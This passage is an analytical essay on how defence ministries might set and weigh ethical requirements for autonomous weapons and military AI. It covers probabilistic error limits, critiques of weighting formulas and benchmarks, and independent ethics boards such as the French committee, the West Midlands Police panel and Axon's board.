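**A system may meet a limit only with some probability.** No sensor can guarantee that a target is military, so a standard that allowed no risk of error would rule out every weapon. A ministry might instead cap the probability of wrongly striking a civilian vehicle at 1% per strike. If errors are independent, the probability of at least one such error in 100 strikes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the risk across all 100 strikes at 1%, the limit would have to be about 0.01% per strike. The ministry therefore has to specify whether the limit applies to a strike, a mission or a whole campaign.

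Officials also make a trade-off when they choose 1% rather than 0.1%, because the stricter limit will probably make the drone miss more tanks. Project teams may not reopen that decision. The percentage governs how much doubt people may accept. The ban on directing attacks at civilians remains absolute because it concerns what they aim at.

The ICRC doubts that a commander could lawfully use a complex swarm whose behaviour is known only as a set of probabilities. Yet artillery is not unlawful merely because gunners know only roughly where a shell will land. The difference must be that gunners have measured the scatter of their shells and can expect it to stay much the same in battle, while nobody can expect that of a swarm whose behaviour changes as it learns.

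Communications links can fail mid-mission, and Van Diggelen and colleagues give poor connections and enemy jamming as reasons why armed forces want autonomy. But civilian standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars set strict requirements for human supervision, intervention and deactivation, or for a fail-safe, as the ICRC (2019) noted. A car can pull over when something goes wrong, but a drone carrying explosives may have no equally safe place to stop.

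Suppose the drone over the road loses its link just after finding a tank. Under a rule of control during use, it must not fire without approval. A rule that someone must be able to disconnect it also forbids firing, because a stop command can no longer reach it. If prior control is enough, the drone may attack as long as the target, area and time remain within the limits set before launch. A drone that always holds fire when it loses contact lets the enemy protect its tanks with a jammer, but if it carries on, nobody can call off the attack if the crew climbs out to surrender.

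A standard could allow a narrow exception. If an operator has already approved an attack on that particular tank, the drone could complete it within a few seconds of losing contact, much as a torpedo carries out a decision made at launch. Once those seconds had passed, the drone would have to abandon the attack and make its warhead safe. The time allowed should depend on how quickly the situation around the tank could change, not on how much the commander wants to destroy it.

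## Weighing values with numbers

Fixed limits may leave a ministry with several acceptable designs. To choose among them, analysts can give each design a weighted score. American forces have used such *multi-criteria methods* to compare army bases and Marine Corps optics. Some researchers now propose having a computer set the weights while it simulates many ethically difficult situations.

### What a weight means

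Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, describe the weighted sum as the most common formula:

**v = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ**

Each *v* on the right is a design's score on one value, each *w* is that value's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Many analysts set the weights by asking how important each value is. Parnell and Trainor, who taught at the US Military Academy, object that this question is poorly defined. A weight is an exchange rate between two scales, so it has to change when either scale changes.

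Suppose the robust vehicle finder detects 95% of camouflaged trucks, and investigators can explain 40% of its errors. The explainable finder detects 85%, and investigators can explain 70% of its errors. The ministry gives both values a weight of 0.5 and scores explanation from 0 (no errors explained) to 1 (all errors explained). Which finder gets the higher total then depends on the detection rate the ministry scores as 0.

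| Detection scale | Robust finder | Explainable finder | What one point of detection is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 0.675 | 0.775 | 1 point of explanation |
| 80% to 100% | 0.575 | 0.475 | 5 points of explanation |

An analyst might choose the shorter scale simply because no finder on offer detects less than 80%. That choice makes detection five times as valuable and reverses the result, even though the weights are still 0.5.

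*Swing weighting* avoids this by having officials compare specific improvements. They say whether they would rather raise detection from 80% to 100% or explanation from 0% to 100%, and how strongly they prefer one to the other. If they value the two improvements equally, each value gets a weight of 0.5 on the shorter scale. On the longer scale, the same judgement gives detection a weight of 5/6 and explanation 1/6. The robust finder ranks first on both scales.

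The UK government's guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, updated in May 2024, says weights must not come from importance alone. It gives the example of a family choosing a car. Safety matters greatly to them, but if all the cars are about equally safe, it should have little weight. This is sound advice for comparing options, but a comparison weighted this way would not show that all the cars were equally dangerous.

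### Utilities and pairwise comparisons

Multi-attribute utility theory replaces plain scores with utilities, usually between 0 and 1, which can also express an attitude to risk. Suppose one detection system finds 85% of trucks in all weather, while another finds 95% on dry days and 75% on wet days, and half the days are wet. Both average 85%. A commander who particularly wants to avoid low detection rates might assign utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1 to rates of 75%, 85% and 95%. The first system then has an expected utility of 0.7 and the second 0.5.

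Other methods derive the weights from pairwise comparisons. In the analytic hierarchy process, officials compare two values at a time. If they judge civilian safety three times as important as speed, and speed twice as important as cost, safety should be six times as important as cost. The weights are then 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. When people's answers are inconsistent, the method calculates compromise weights. Each comparison is easy to make, but "three times as important", like any other importance weight, is undefined unless officials know the scales.

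Officials can also compare designs in pairs, but adding or removing one design may then change how the others rank. Suppose a fast finder is 3.5 times as good as a clear one on speed, the clear finder is three times as good on clarity, and both values count equally. If each value's total is divided between the finders in these ratios, the fast one leads by 0.51 to 0.49. If another supplier then offers an exact copy of the fast finder, the totals are divided among three designs. The clear finder now leads with 0.36 to 0.32 for each of the fast ones, although neither original has changed. *A modified axiomatic foundation of the analytic hierarchy process* (2020) gives a numerical example in which adding or removing an option has about a 94% chance of causing a reversal.

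### Deriving weights from simulations

All these methods need people to supply the judgements. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) look for a substitute for those judgements when a computer simulates far more situations than people could assess. Under their plan, a decision-maker first approves a way to measure each ethical attribute. The computer then weights the attributes during the simulation, and a commander makes the final choice from a few options. The US Department of Defense partly funded the work.

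Akay and colleagues derive the weights from variation. For each option *m* and attribute *r*, they calculate the variance of the utility across many situations. They divide it by the sum of that attribute's variances over all the options, which gives a share, p(m,r). Three formulas turn these shares into raw weights:

- **Information content:** E(r) = −Σ p(m,r) log₂ p(m,r). This is the attribute's *entropy*, which is highest when its variance is the same for every option.
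- **Information gain with a human expectation:** Σ p(m,r) log [p(m,r) / q(m,r)], where q(m,r) is the share that an expert predicted. The sum is zero if the prediction was exactly right and grows as the simulation departs from it.
- **Information gain from data alone:** E(r) − Σ (1 − E(j)), where the sum covers every other attribute *j*.

Dividing each raw weight by the total makes the weights add up to 1.

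Akay and colleagues give the example of an autonomous weapon facing a column of enemy armour. The example uses two attributes, force protection and proportionality. Force protection stands for the military advantage of attacking, and a higher utility for proportionality makes an attack more likely to be permissible. The options are two kinds of scenario in which a force might use the weapon. They drew 1,200 random samples instead of running a real simulation.

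| | Force protection: mean (variance) | Proportionality: mean (variance) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 15 (7.0) | 4 (1.0) |
| Scenario 2 | 8 (2.5) | 10 (4.0) |

The variance shares are therefore 0.74 and 0.26 for force protection, and 0.2 and 0.8 for proportionality. The expert had predicted 0.7 and 0.3, and 0.1 and 0.9. The three formulas give these results:

| Formula | Weight of force protection | Weight of proportionality | Score of scenario 1 | Score of scenario 2 | Ranked first |
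|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information content | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 | Scenario 1 |
| Gain with a human expectation | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 | Scenario 2 |
| Gain from data alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 | Scenario 1 |

Let *w* be the weight of force protection and 1 − *w* the weight of proportionality. Scenario 1 scores 15*w* + 4(1 − *w*) and scenario 2 scores 8*w* + 10(1 − *w*), so scenario 1 ranks first only when *w* is above 6/13, or about 0.46. Scenario 1 has 7 more points of force protection and 6 fewer of proportionality, so it should rank first only if those 7 points are worth more than those 6. Whether they are is a moral and military question, but the formulas set *w* from the pattern of variances.

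### What the formulas measure

Akay and colleagues say that an attribute should not have a high weight if its variance is similar for every option, because it then does little to distinguish them. But the first formula gives such an attribute a higher weight. For example, if two options had variances of 5 and 5 for force protection, and 1 and 9 for proportionality, force protection would get the higher weight, 0.68.

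The usual entropy method gives more weight to attributes with lower entropy. *A Robust Sustainability Assessment Methodology for Aircraft Parts* (2024), which compares designs for a fuselage panel, uses it among other methods. Applied to the variance shares in the weapon example, it gives force protection a weight of 0.38 instead of 0.54, and scenario 2 ranks first. But correcting the weights to favour lower entropy would not make them measure moral importance. Zhu, Tian and Yan (2020), in *Effectiveness of Entropy Weight Method in Decision-Making*, conclude that the usual method cannot correctly reflect importance and distorts decisions.

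The first formula also ignores the size of the variances and uses only their shares of the total, so two variances of 0.01 give the same entropy as two of 100. Akay and colleagues want casualties to count for less if they stay high in every scenario and so vary little, but this formula would not reliably achieve that. The aim is also unsafe on its own, because high casualties under every option are a strong reason to reject all the options, although they may not help a commander choose among them.

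The second formula weights an attribute by how much its variation differs from the expert's prediction, not by its moral importance. An attribute whose variation exactly matches the prediction gets no weight. If the expert had correctly predicted shares of 0.2 and 0.8 for proportionality, its weight would fall from 0.93 to zero, and scenario 1 would win by 15 to 8. A better forecast would remove proportionality from the decision, even though nothing about the weapon or the people at risk had changed. If the expert predicted every attribute correctly, all the raw weights would be zero and the formula would give no answer.

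The third formula always gives equal weights, because every attribute has the same raw weight. With two attributes, that raw weight is E(1) + E(2) − 1. With *R* attributes, it is the sum of all the entropies minus (R − 1). The simulation therefore contributes nothing to this ranking. Akay and colleagues describe the formula in words as the difference between an attribute's entropy and the average entropy of the others, but that version would also fail, because those differences always add up to zero and so can't be divided by their total.

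Akay and colleagues anticipate the objection that information is not the same as subjective importance. They accept the distinction but reply that importance enters through the utility scales. The decision-maker has to approve each measure as an acceptable proxy for an ethical dimension, and its range as a reflection of how much that dimension matters.

This reply places the moral judgement sensibly, but it makes the formulas largely unnecessary. If a commander has approved scales on which a point of force protection is worth a point of proportionality, the computer can just add the points. The second formula would instead make one point of proportionality worth about 13 of force protection, a rate the commander never approved. The scales in the example are also unclear, because the paper defines utilities as running from 0 to 1 but the averages run from 4 to 15.

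The scales matter because shrinking one doesn't change its variance shares, so the first formula's weights stay the same. If officials shrank the force-protection scale by 30%, its means would fall to 10.5 and 5.6 with no change in weight, so scenario 2 would come first. A swing weight would rise to offset the smaller scale, which would keep the ranking the same.

Akay and colleagues also suggest that an autonomous system could use the approach when deciding whether to fire. That would remove their main safeguard, the commander's final choice. Even in a planning tool, that safeguard is partial, because the weights influence which options the commander sees.

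### Consistency, records and speed

Values can still be weighed with numbers despite the flaws in these formulas. A weighted sum trades values against each other at the same rate for every option, which people judging case by case may fail to do. US law required the army to evaluate about 100 installations with the same model for the 2005 base closures. According to Parnell and Trainor, analysts scored each base on 40 attributes and gave each attribute an unscaled weight of up to 100.

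Numerical weights also leave a record that others can question. The analysts defined an attribute as important if the army would find it hard to change, so land for heavy manoeuvres received 100 and facilities for urban-warfare training received 10. A senior decision-maker objected that urban training was critical to the war on terrorism. The analysts explained that the army could build such facilities at another base but could hardly buy another huge training area, and the decision-maker accepted the weight. The same matrix helped the analysts explain their reasoning to army auditors and GAO.

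Akay and colleagues justify automation by the need for speed, since nobody could deliberate over every choice in a very large simulation. That need supports automating the scoring more than automating the weights, because a commander can set an exchange rate between values once and a computer can then apply it to every choice.

Weighing values at a consistent rate is useful only if the rate is defensible. *Unreliable Protection* (2020) tested how people apply the legal rule of proportionality. Its participants included 289 academics from 11 countries and 234 military officers, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. Unlike laypeople, the experts and officers responded well to the relevant factors. But *In Bello Proportionality*, an article about the study's philosophical implications, reports that the experts did not reasonably converge on how many civilian deaths were acceptable. A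 ministry that fixed one number would treat its cases consistently, but the number would be contested.

### Compensation and the limits of measurement

A weighted sum is *compensatory*, meaning that a gain on one value can make up for a loss on another. *On Some Statistical and Axiomatic Properties of the Injury Severity Score* (2021) points out that such sums have the advantage of a constant rate of exchange. But a drone that passes 95% of its trials on each of four criteria and only 20% on protecting bystanders still averages 80%.

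*Ratings and rankings* (2011) recommends not combining groups of indicators that strongly conflict, and considering methods that let high scores offset low ones less. One such method is to raise each score to the power of its weight, then multiply the results. With equal weights, scenario 1 then scores √(15 × 4), or about 7.7, and scenario 2 scores √(8 × 10), or about 8.9. This reverses the result of the equally weighted sum, because multiplication penalises the low score of 4 more heavily. The same weights can therefore mean different things in different formulas, as *PEJWAK* (2026) also observes.

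*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) combines scores by taking the lowest instead of adding them up. It presents a benchmark for autonomous systems, which DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded. The benchmark breaks the Defense Innovation Board's five recommended principles down into 135 observable behaviours, such as detecting a particular vehicle. Each test has a difficulty from 0 to 100, and a system that passes earns that number. If it passes several tests that belong together, its score is the lowest of their difficulties. A separate "confidence" figure gives the share of tests it passed.

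Diller and colleagues tried the benchmark on a simulated drone searching for targets such as a mobile radar, in 215 configurations. Reporting the criteria separately revealed that, although the drone classified objects well and usually completed its mission, it often marked targets near civilian bystanders, even in easy conditions. They concluded that nobody should deploy the drone where bystanders are likely.

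But the benchmark can give a system a higher score for failing a test. In a worked example, a system that passes tests of difficulty 30, 50 and 80 scores 30 with 100% confidence. If it fails the easiest test and passes the others, it scores 50 with 67% confidence. This happens because the score is the lowest difficulty among the tests the system passed. Diller and colleagues defend the two figures as a way to track successes and failures separately, but a buyer who looked only at the score would reward the worse performance, so the buyer should set a minimum confidence first.

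It is also unclear how much of ethics such tests can measure. In the vehicle-detection example, the "ethical difficulty" depends on sunlight, rain, fog and altitude, which mainly affect how well the drone can see. Other settings in the trial, such as the number of civilians and their distance from the target, come closer to the moral problem. Diller and colleagues acknowledge that simulation cannot quantify the reliability of a physical kill switch or resistance to physical tampering.

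DARPA has seven contractors, including the University of New South Wales (UNSW), working on such measurements in a programme called ASIMOV. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible" (DARPA, 2024). The case for trying is that a buyer cannot judge from general principles alone whether a particular weapon is ready. Deane-Peter Baker, who leads the Australian project, said international debate had so far stayed "at a level of generality" (UNSW, 2025). Specific tests are worth having even if they cover only part of what matters. Akay and colleagues would let the commander judge the principles that nobody can measure, although a commander under pressure may give more attention to the score.

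### Minimum scores and sensitivity analysis

The UK guidance limits how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses by rejecting options that fail a minimum standard before any weighting begins. If the minimum for proportionality were 5, scenario 1, which averages 4, would fail whatever the weights. Every strike has to be lawful, so a good average is not enough, and testers also need to know how many individual situations fell below the minimum.

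To avoid false precision, the army analysts rounded their weights to the nearest 5, because they did not know enough to justify a weight as precise as 74. They also left out proposed attributes whose weights were too small to affect the result.

*Sensitivity analysis* shows whether an error in the weights would matter, by recalculating the ranking with different weights or scores. In an example from the UK guidance, option A leads option C by 85 to 78.5 when the second of four criteria has a weight of 50%. Raising that weight to 60%, and taking five percentage points each from the first and fourth criteria, puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. A group that cannot agree on weights can use such a test to find out whether its disagreement affects the choice, and according to Parnell and Trainor it often does not.

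In the weapon example, the choice of weighting formula changes which scenario ranks first. The three formulas give force protection weights of 0.54, 0.07 and 0.50, and scenario 1 ranks first only if that weight is above 0.46. A commander told only that scenario 1 ranks first would miss this. It would be more useful to report the 0.46 threshold and explain what a point on each scale means. Analysts should also vary how the scores are combined, because multiplying them instead of adding them moves the threshold to about 0.59.

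### Who sets the scales

These methods differ in who sets the scales. Akay and colleagues leave approval to the decision-maker and ask a subject expert for predictions. Under the UK guidance, stakeholders and experts set scores and weights in a workshop with a trained facilitator. In the base study, analysts designed the matrix, stakeholders discussed it and army leaders approved each attribute's place in it. Horvitz and colleagues point out that even including or excluding a factor builds values into a system, so the choice of attributes needs approval too.

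Diller and colleagues let the benchmark's user adjust the tables that convert conditions such as rain and fog into difficulty ratings. This makes sense when a navy and an army work in different weather. But a user keen to field a drone could rate light rain as very difficult and so make an ordinary pass look impressive. The user should therefore have to settle the tables before the trials and justify any later change.

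Similarly, the army analysts judged importance before they had scores for the bases, and did not change those judgements when the scores came in. They changed only their estimates of how much the bases differed on each attribute, which the data could correct.

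## Ranking values case by case through an independent ethics board

A weighted sum trades values at the same rate for every option. Judges who face conflicting constitutional rights usually decide instead which right prevails in the case before them, and leave open which would prevail in others. Taddeo and colleagues adapt this practice to military AI in the 2024 article that set out the six-stage lifecycle. They propose an independent board of experts and stakeholders that would first choose how finely to model the lifecycle, then interpret what each principle requires at each point, and finally decide which principles give way in which uses.

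They borrow from constitutional law because constitutional principles and AI principles both state values in plain, general words and usually don't rank them, so the values compete. The comparison is weaker on authority, because a court's ruling binds the government, whereas a ministry writes its own AI principles and can ignore a board's reading of them. Judges' techniques may still be useful, but the board has to get its authority from somewhere else.

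### How finely to model the lifecycle

The first step uses a concept from computer science, the *level of abstraction*, which is a choice of what to observe about a thing for a given purpose. An engineer who wants a faster car looks at its shape and weight, while a buyer may look at its colour. Taddeo and colleagues combine three views of military AI: the steps of its lifecycle, the people accountable for each step, and the ethical risks that can arise at each step.

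Their model describes work at a level of detail between broad stages and individual tasks. "Evaluation" alone would be too coarse, and a list of every script an engineer runs would be too fine. "Test for robustness" and "select deployment strategy" are about right. One risk listed at the evaluation stage is a vague specification for deployment. A board that saw this entry for the vehicle finder could ask whether officers may use the software in a town after it passed its tests in open country.

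Taddeo and colleagues warn against adopting a ready-made model of the AI lifecycle. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes one in its AI risk framework, but it wrote the framework for organisations in any sector, not to help them interpret ethical principles. The model could therefore miss steps at which military projects go wrong. A British board might do better to add steps from the ministry's own procurement cycle.

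### Reading a principle by its purpose

For the second step, Taddeo and colleagues consider five methods that judges use to interpret constitutions, and reject four. A literal reading relies on the exact words and a contextual reading on the words around them, and both can miss a principle's aim. A historical reading is based on what the legislators intended, but no parliament passed these principles. A comparative reading is based on how other courts have read similar texts, but AI ethics has no such tradition yet.

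The remaining method is *teleological*, or interpretation by purpose. The board identifies the values and rights that a principle protects, then chooses requirements that will protect them in practice. It may consult the documents that officials produced while drafting the principle. This reintroduces some of the history that Taddeo and colleagues rejected, because drafting papers are evidence of what the ministry intended. A board that ignored these papers could arrive at a stricter principle than the ministry agreed to.

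Their worked example applies the British principle of Human-Centricity to procurement. They take its purpose to be respect for the environment and for the people whom a system may affect, balanced against military necessity. Before a project could leave the procurement stage, a board might require:

- an analysis of the ethical risks, with an effective plan to reduce them
- a cost-benefit analysis showing that the system has military value and that any breaches of rights or values are proportionate
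- a comparison showing that the system is more sustainable than the alternatives
- evidence that the supplier is transparent, keeps traceable records and has no history of withholding necessary information.

The example is hypothetical, since no board wrote these requirements. The last one could help a ministry buying the vehicle finder, because officials could reject a secretive supplier before paying anything. The cost-benefit analysis is more of a problem, because whoever writes it has to decide how many wrongly flagged cars a safer convoy is worth, and the board is supposed to make that kind of judgement for the staff. Taddeo and colleagues say the board may have to rule on whether a project has met its requirements. Unless the board also says what counts as proportionate, the project team will decide that itself.

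### Conditional precedence and tolerance thresholds

The third step uses the legal philosopher Robert Alexy's idea of *conditional precedence*, in which which of two principles takes priority depends on the conditions. The conditions here are the system's purpose and the circumstances of its use, such as a particular theatre of war. The board bases its ruling on how likely each ethical risk is and how much harm it would do.

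Taddeo and colleagues suggest that the board express such rulings as *tolerance thresholds*, which state how far a system may fall short of a requirement in a given use. If a supplier does not make its system transparent or traceable, nobody may be able to establish who was responsible for an error, whether the system handles logistics or applies force. But a lost shipment of spare parts does far less harm than a wrongful strike, so the board would tolerate more opacity in the logistics system.

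The two vehicle finders from the weighting example illustrate this, with invented thresholds. Investigators can explain 40% of the robust finder's errors and 70% of the explainable finder's.

| Use | Errors that investigators must be able to explain | Finders that pass | Value that takes precedence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating the force's own trucks for maintenance | At least 30% | Both | Robustness | Robust finder |
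| Proposing targets for strikes | At least 60% | Explainable finder only | Transparency | Explainable finder |

The board reaches opposite results for the two uses without setting a general rule for trading robustness against transparency. The next team with a targeting project can start from the board's ruling.

The logistics example is easier than most real conflicts because it covers the harm from only one kind of failure. Poor robustness is also more dangerous in a strike than in a depot, since software that handles unusual images badly may mark a bus as a military truck. Higher stakes therefore strengthen the case for both explainability and robustness, and the board has to judge which case they strengthen more. Thresholds can also clash. If the board also required targeting software to detect at least 90% of camouflaged trucks, neither finder would qualify, because the explainable one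 detects only 85%.

In a book-chapter version of the article, Taddeo and colleagues call the third step "harmonization" instead of balancing. That term fits conflicts that a better design can remove. If a conflict persists, one principle still has to give way, and "balancing" describes this more accurately. Legal prohibitions must stay out of the ranking because they are fixed limits.

### The argument for an independent board

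A ministry could follow these three steps with its own staff. Taddeo and colleagues argue that it should not:

1. Ethical principles are so general that people can interpret them in several ways.
2. People inside an organisation may choose the interpretation that is most convenient for them, or use the principles to make existing practice look ethical.
3. If the institution does not interpret the principles, individual employees have to, and they may lack the expertise and resources.
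4. An independent board with the right experts would be harder to manipulate and better qualified.
5. If the board also includes everyone with a legitimate interest, and they reach agreement through fair discussion, its guidance is legitimate.
6. Such a board should therefore interpret and balance the principles.

The third premise concerns *ethics devolution*, in which an institution shifts this burden to its individual staff. Taddeo and colleagues fear that these employees will oversimplify ethical problems, for instance by treating them as matters of health and safety. They also expect that staff who can rely on independent experts will take ethics more seriously.

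The fifth premise comes from the discourse ethics of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which holds that people justify norms by discussing them until they find one whose effects everyone involved could accept as fair. The theory assumes that every legitimate interest is represented, that participants seriously consider one another's interests, that arguments count for more than rank, and that agreement is possible. Taddeo and colleagues therefore want stakeholders to take part in the ethical analysis, not just give officials their views beforehand. The board would include at least the defence institution, technology suppliers, civil society and non-governmental organisations such as the ICRC.

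The first three premises are plausible for any large organisation. The others depend on how boards behave in practice, and Taddeo and colleagues report no trial of their board. The closest evidence comes from advisory bodies with a published record.

### Who appoints the members, and who is missing

France has had a Defence Ethics Committee since January 2020. The minister appoints its 18 members for three-year terms, renewable once, according to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025). At least eight of the members listed in the opinion held military rank, active or retired, or worked for the arms procurement directorate. The others included a neurologist, a historian and the chair, a senior judge from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. None was listed with a post at a humanitarian organisation.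 The British ministry's panel is no more independent, since its chair is the ministry's top civil servant, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Expert Advisory Panel TORs* (2020).

A board appointed by a minister can still act independently. Governments appoint judges in many countries, and those judges can rule against the government largely because it cannot easily remove them. A fixed term gives board members some of the same protection. A renewable term weakens that protection, because a member who wants to be reappointed has a reason not to annoy the minister, so a single, longer term would be safer.

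Representing the people whom a military system may harm is harder. In *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024) studied a data ethics committee that advises West Midlands Police in England. They drew on the committee's papers and 26 interviews with committee members, police staff and people from community groups. Two of the eight researchers sit on the committee, and one of them chairs it, but colleagues with no direct link to it analysed the interviews with its members. Even in a single English region, the committee struggled to recruit community representatives. Some people did not know what it did, and others feared their lack of technical knowledge would leave them exposed in meetings.

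A defence board would have to represent drivers in a country that its own forces may one day attack. Taddeo and colleagues want civil society groups and the ICRC to speak for non-combatants. The ICRC may be unwilling, because it needs every side in a war to regard it as neutral, and joining one side's board could damage that trust. Refugees and aid workers from past wars could improve the board's guidance by describing what it is like to drive past a foreign checkpoint. But they would have no mandate from the people now at risk, so the board could not claim that everyone affected had agreed.

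### What the board is allowed to know

Habermas's theory also assumes that the participants know what they are discussing. In defence, much of the relevant information is secret. A board whose members all have security clearance can see more of it, but they cannot fully explain their reasons to the groups they speak for.

The West Midlands committee often lacked information for more ordinary reasons. Data scientists presented most projects, and they did not control how officers would use the software. In July 2021 the minutes recorded a complaint that it was "really hard" to assess a model's ethical impact without knowing how the force would use it. Projects also had no clear route back to the committee after they went into service. A defence board in the same position could approve the vehicle finder as an aid to analysts and never learn that a unit had started using it for strikes.

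Board members can also miss a problem in the documents they receive. One West Midlands model predicts which offenders will commit seriously harmful crimes. An internal evaluation covering September 2021 to April 2022 put its precision at 0.38, which means that about 62 of every 100 people it flagged were false alarms. Its overall accuracy was 0.92, because most offenders were not at risk of committing such crimes and the model correctly did not flag them. The committee received the evaluation in November 2022, but the minutes of that meeting and later ones record no comment on the fall in precision. The minutes are not a full transcript, so someone may have raised it. Even a board with computer scientists needs time to go through such figures, and its non-specialist members need someone to explain which ones matter.

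### Whether anyone follows the advice

The West Midlands committee has no power to stop a project, but it has clearly influenced some. One national project was meant to predict who would commit an offence with a gun or knife within two years. Its developers reported a figure of 54%, which the committee repeatedly told them was not good enough. The developers then found a coding error and learned that the true figure was much lower. The police dropped the project, partly because of the committee's objections. In another case, the force stopped giving a model records of stop-and-searches that had found nothing. A police interviewee said the model was just as accurate without them.

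The committee has since become the Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel. Its *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* describes its review of a chatbot that answers non-emergency calls. After members raised concerns, the force began telling callers that they were not talking to a person, and the developers let callers bypass the bot and reach a human. The panel also asked the developers of an algorithm that estimates the risk from stalkers to come back after further work. The panel is describing its own success, but the changes are specific enough for others to check.

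The French committee works at a more general level. Its chair, Bernard Pêcheur, told members of parliament in December 2025 that the minister had created it to explain ethical challenges and propose options, not to punish faults (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 27*, 2025). By then it had delivered seven opinions, all public, on subjects from augmented soldiers to space power. The École de guerre économique's *Cadre juridique, éthique et normatif* credits the committee's 2021 opinion with consolidating the French position on autonomous weapons. France rejects weapons that select and engage targets without sufficient human involvement, but allows partly autonomous ones under strict conditions. The committee has therefore helped to settle policy, but its published opinions do not rule on particular systems, which the board proposed by Taddeo and colleagues would sometimes have to do.

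The ethics board of Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns, lost its influence when a decision became urgent. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with earlier successes, including Axon's decisions to keep facial recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool that collected social media data. In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a much larger plan to station such drones in schools and other public places. It had not consulted the board on this plan, although it had committed to doing so. Axon's chief executive argued that the drone could save lives and that the public should discuss the idea, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*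 (2022).

Nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned over its plan for Taser-armed drones, and the company halted the plan. The publicity stopped it after the board's vote had failed to, but members who have resigned cannot use this pressure again. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that the company later bought a maker of military drones. Members of a defence board might not be able to apply such pressure even once, because secrecy rules could prevent them from telling the public why they had left.

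Taddeo and colleagues accept that their method will achieve little unless the institution trains its staff and enforces the guidance. Another project by Taddeo's group examined these internal factors and produced a framework for managing tensions between defence necessity and ethical principles, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Mariarosaria Taddeo*. The British ministry's research laboratory funded that project too.

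### Deadlock, urgency and a bad ruling

Discourse ethics aims at agreement, but the Axon vote shows that informed people can discuss a proposal at length and still disagree. If a defence board required consensus, four members out of 12 could block a ruling. If it required only a majority, it could decide more often, but it could no longer say that its guidance was acceptable to everyone. It would need another source of legitimacy, such as a mandate from parliament.

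The rules also have to specify what happens when the board can't decide. If a project must wait, opponents can block it by refusing to agree. If it may go ahead, the ministry gains by letting the discussion drag on. A sensible default would depend on the use. A maintenance tool could proceed under standard conditions, while software that proposes targets would have to wait.

The board would also need a way to handle urgent cases. The West Midlands committee normally meets every three months, which is far too slow for a unit that wants to retrain its vehicle finder because the enemy has changed its camouflage. Taddeo and colleagues suggest that the board write default requirements for systems below a certain level of risk and review only the riskier ones individually. This would save time on routine projects but not on a dangerous system that a commander needs urgently. The board could prepare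 for some of these cases by ruling in advance on foreseeable conditions, such as a move from open country to a town.

The French committee gives commanders more freedom. It recommends that they be able to adjust how much a system does automatically, depending on the circumstances, and that they report these decisions to a higher authority. In effect, the commander decides which value takes precedence. A commander knows more about the situation than any board could, but also has the most to gain from a convenient interpretation. An independent board is meant to reduce that danger. It would be safer for the board to set limits and commanders to choose within them, with a review of their choices soon afterwards.

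Someone has to be accountable if the board's ruling is wrong, but an advisory board can end up making decisions for which it does not have to answer. Suppose it accepts a threshold for the vehicle finder, and a strike then kills a family in a car. The board's members did not command anyone or approve the attack, and the ministry can say that it followed independent advice. In the West Midlands, the chief constable and the elected Police and Crime Commissioner remain responsible for deciding whether a project goes ahead. But one police interviewee complained that finished tools sat unused because staff were waiting for a permission that the committee had no authority to give.

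A ministry could prevent this by having a named official accept or reject each ruling in writing. The official would be accountable for the decision, and the board for its reasoning. Oswald and colleagues recommend that the West Midlands committee explain its advice and that someone record its effect. They also propose a "precedent bank" of past projects. This would be especially useful for conditional precedence, because a board that ranks values case by case can easily treat similar cases differently. Police committees already face this risk. Sorell (2024), in *AI-related data ethics oversight in UK policing*, finds that two of them rely heavily on necessity and proportionality, concepts broad enough to support more than one answer. With a record of earlier rulings, a team whose vehicle finder failed the 60% threshold could check whether the board had held the last supplier to the same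 figure.

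## Asking the public and experts which values matter most

An ethics board draws its authority from its members' expertise and the quality of their discussion. Some researchers instead ask large samples of citizens what they would build into a military system.

### The argument from public mandate

Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous military systems beyond human control*, start from the idea that a democratic government holds its monopoly on force on behalf of its citizens. Spelled out, the argument runs:

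1. Armed forces in a democracy act on behalf of the citizens.
2. Anyone who acts on behalf of others should be guided by their values.
3. The design of a military system favours some values over others.
4. Citizens' values may differ from those that experts would choose, and researchers can find out what they are.
5. Designers should therefore find out citizens' values and build them in.

The second premise needs a limit, because nobody can authorise someone else to do what they have no right to do themselves. A lawyer pursues a client's aims, for example, but may not bribe a juror even if the client wants it. Citizens' values can therefore guide an army only as far as its duties to other people allow. Elections already give ministers a mandate, but no election is decided by the alarm threshold of a vehicle finder, so ministers can't infer voters' views on it from the result.

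The fourth premise is a factual claim, and the Australian research largely tests it. Specialists disagree about whether such research is part of their job. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, report on a session at that year's military AI summit in Seoul. The audience split evenly on whether human-centred testing includes asking stakeholders for their values to set requirements.

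There is also a legal argument for asking the public. Boshuijzen-van Burken appeals to the Martens Clause, which refers to the "dictates of public conscience". Weapons reviewers consider these dictates when no rule covers a case. But the preferences people express in a survey may not reflect the public conscience.

### Seventeen people write the menu

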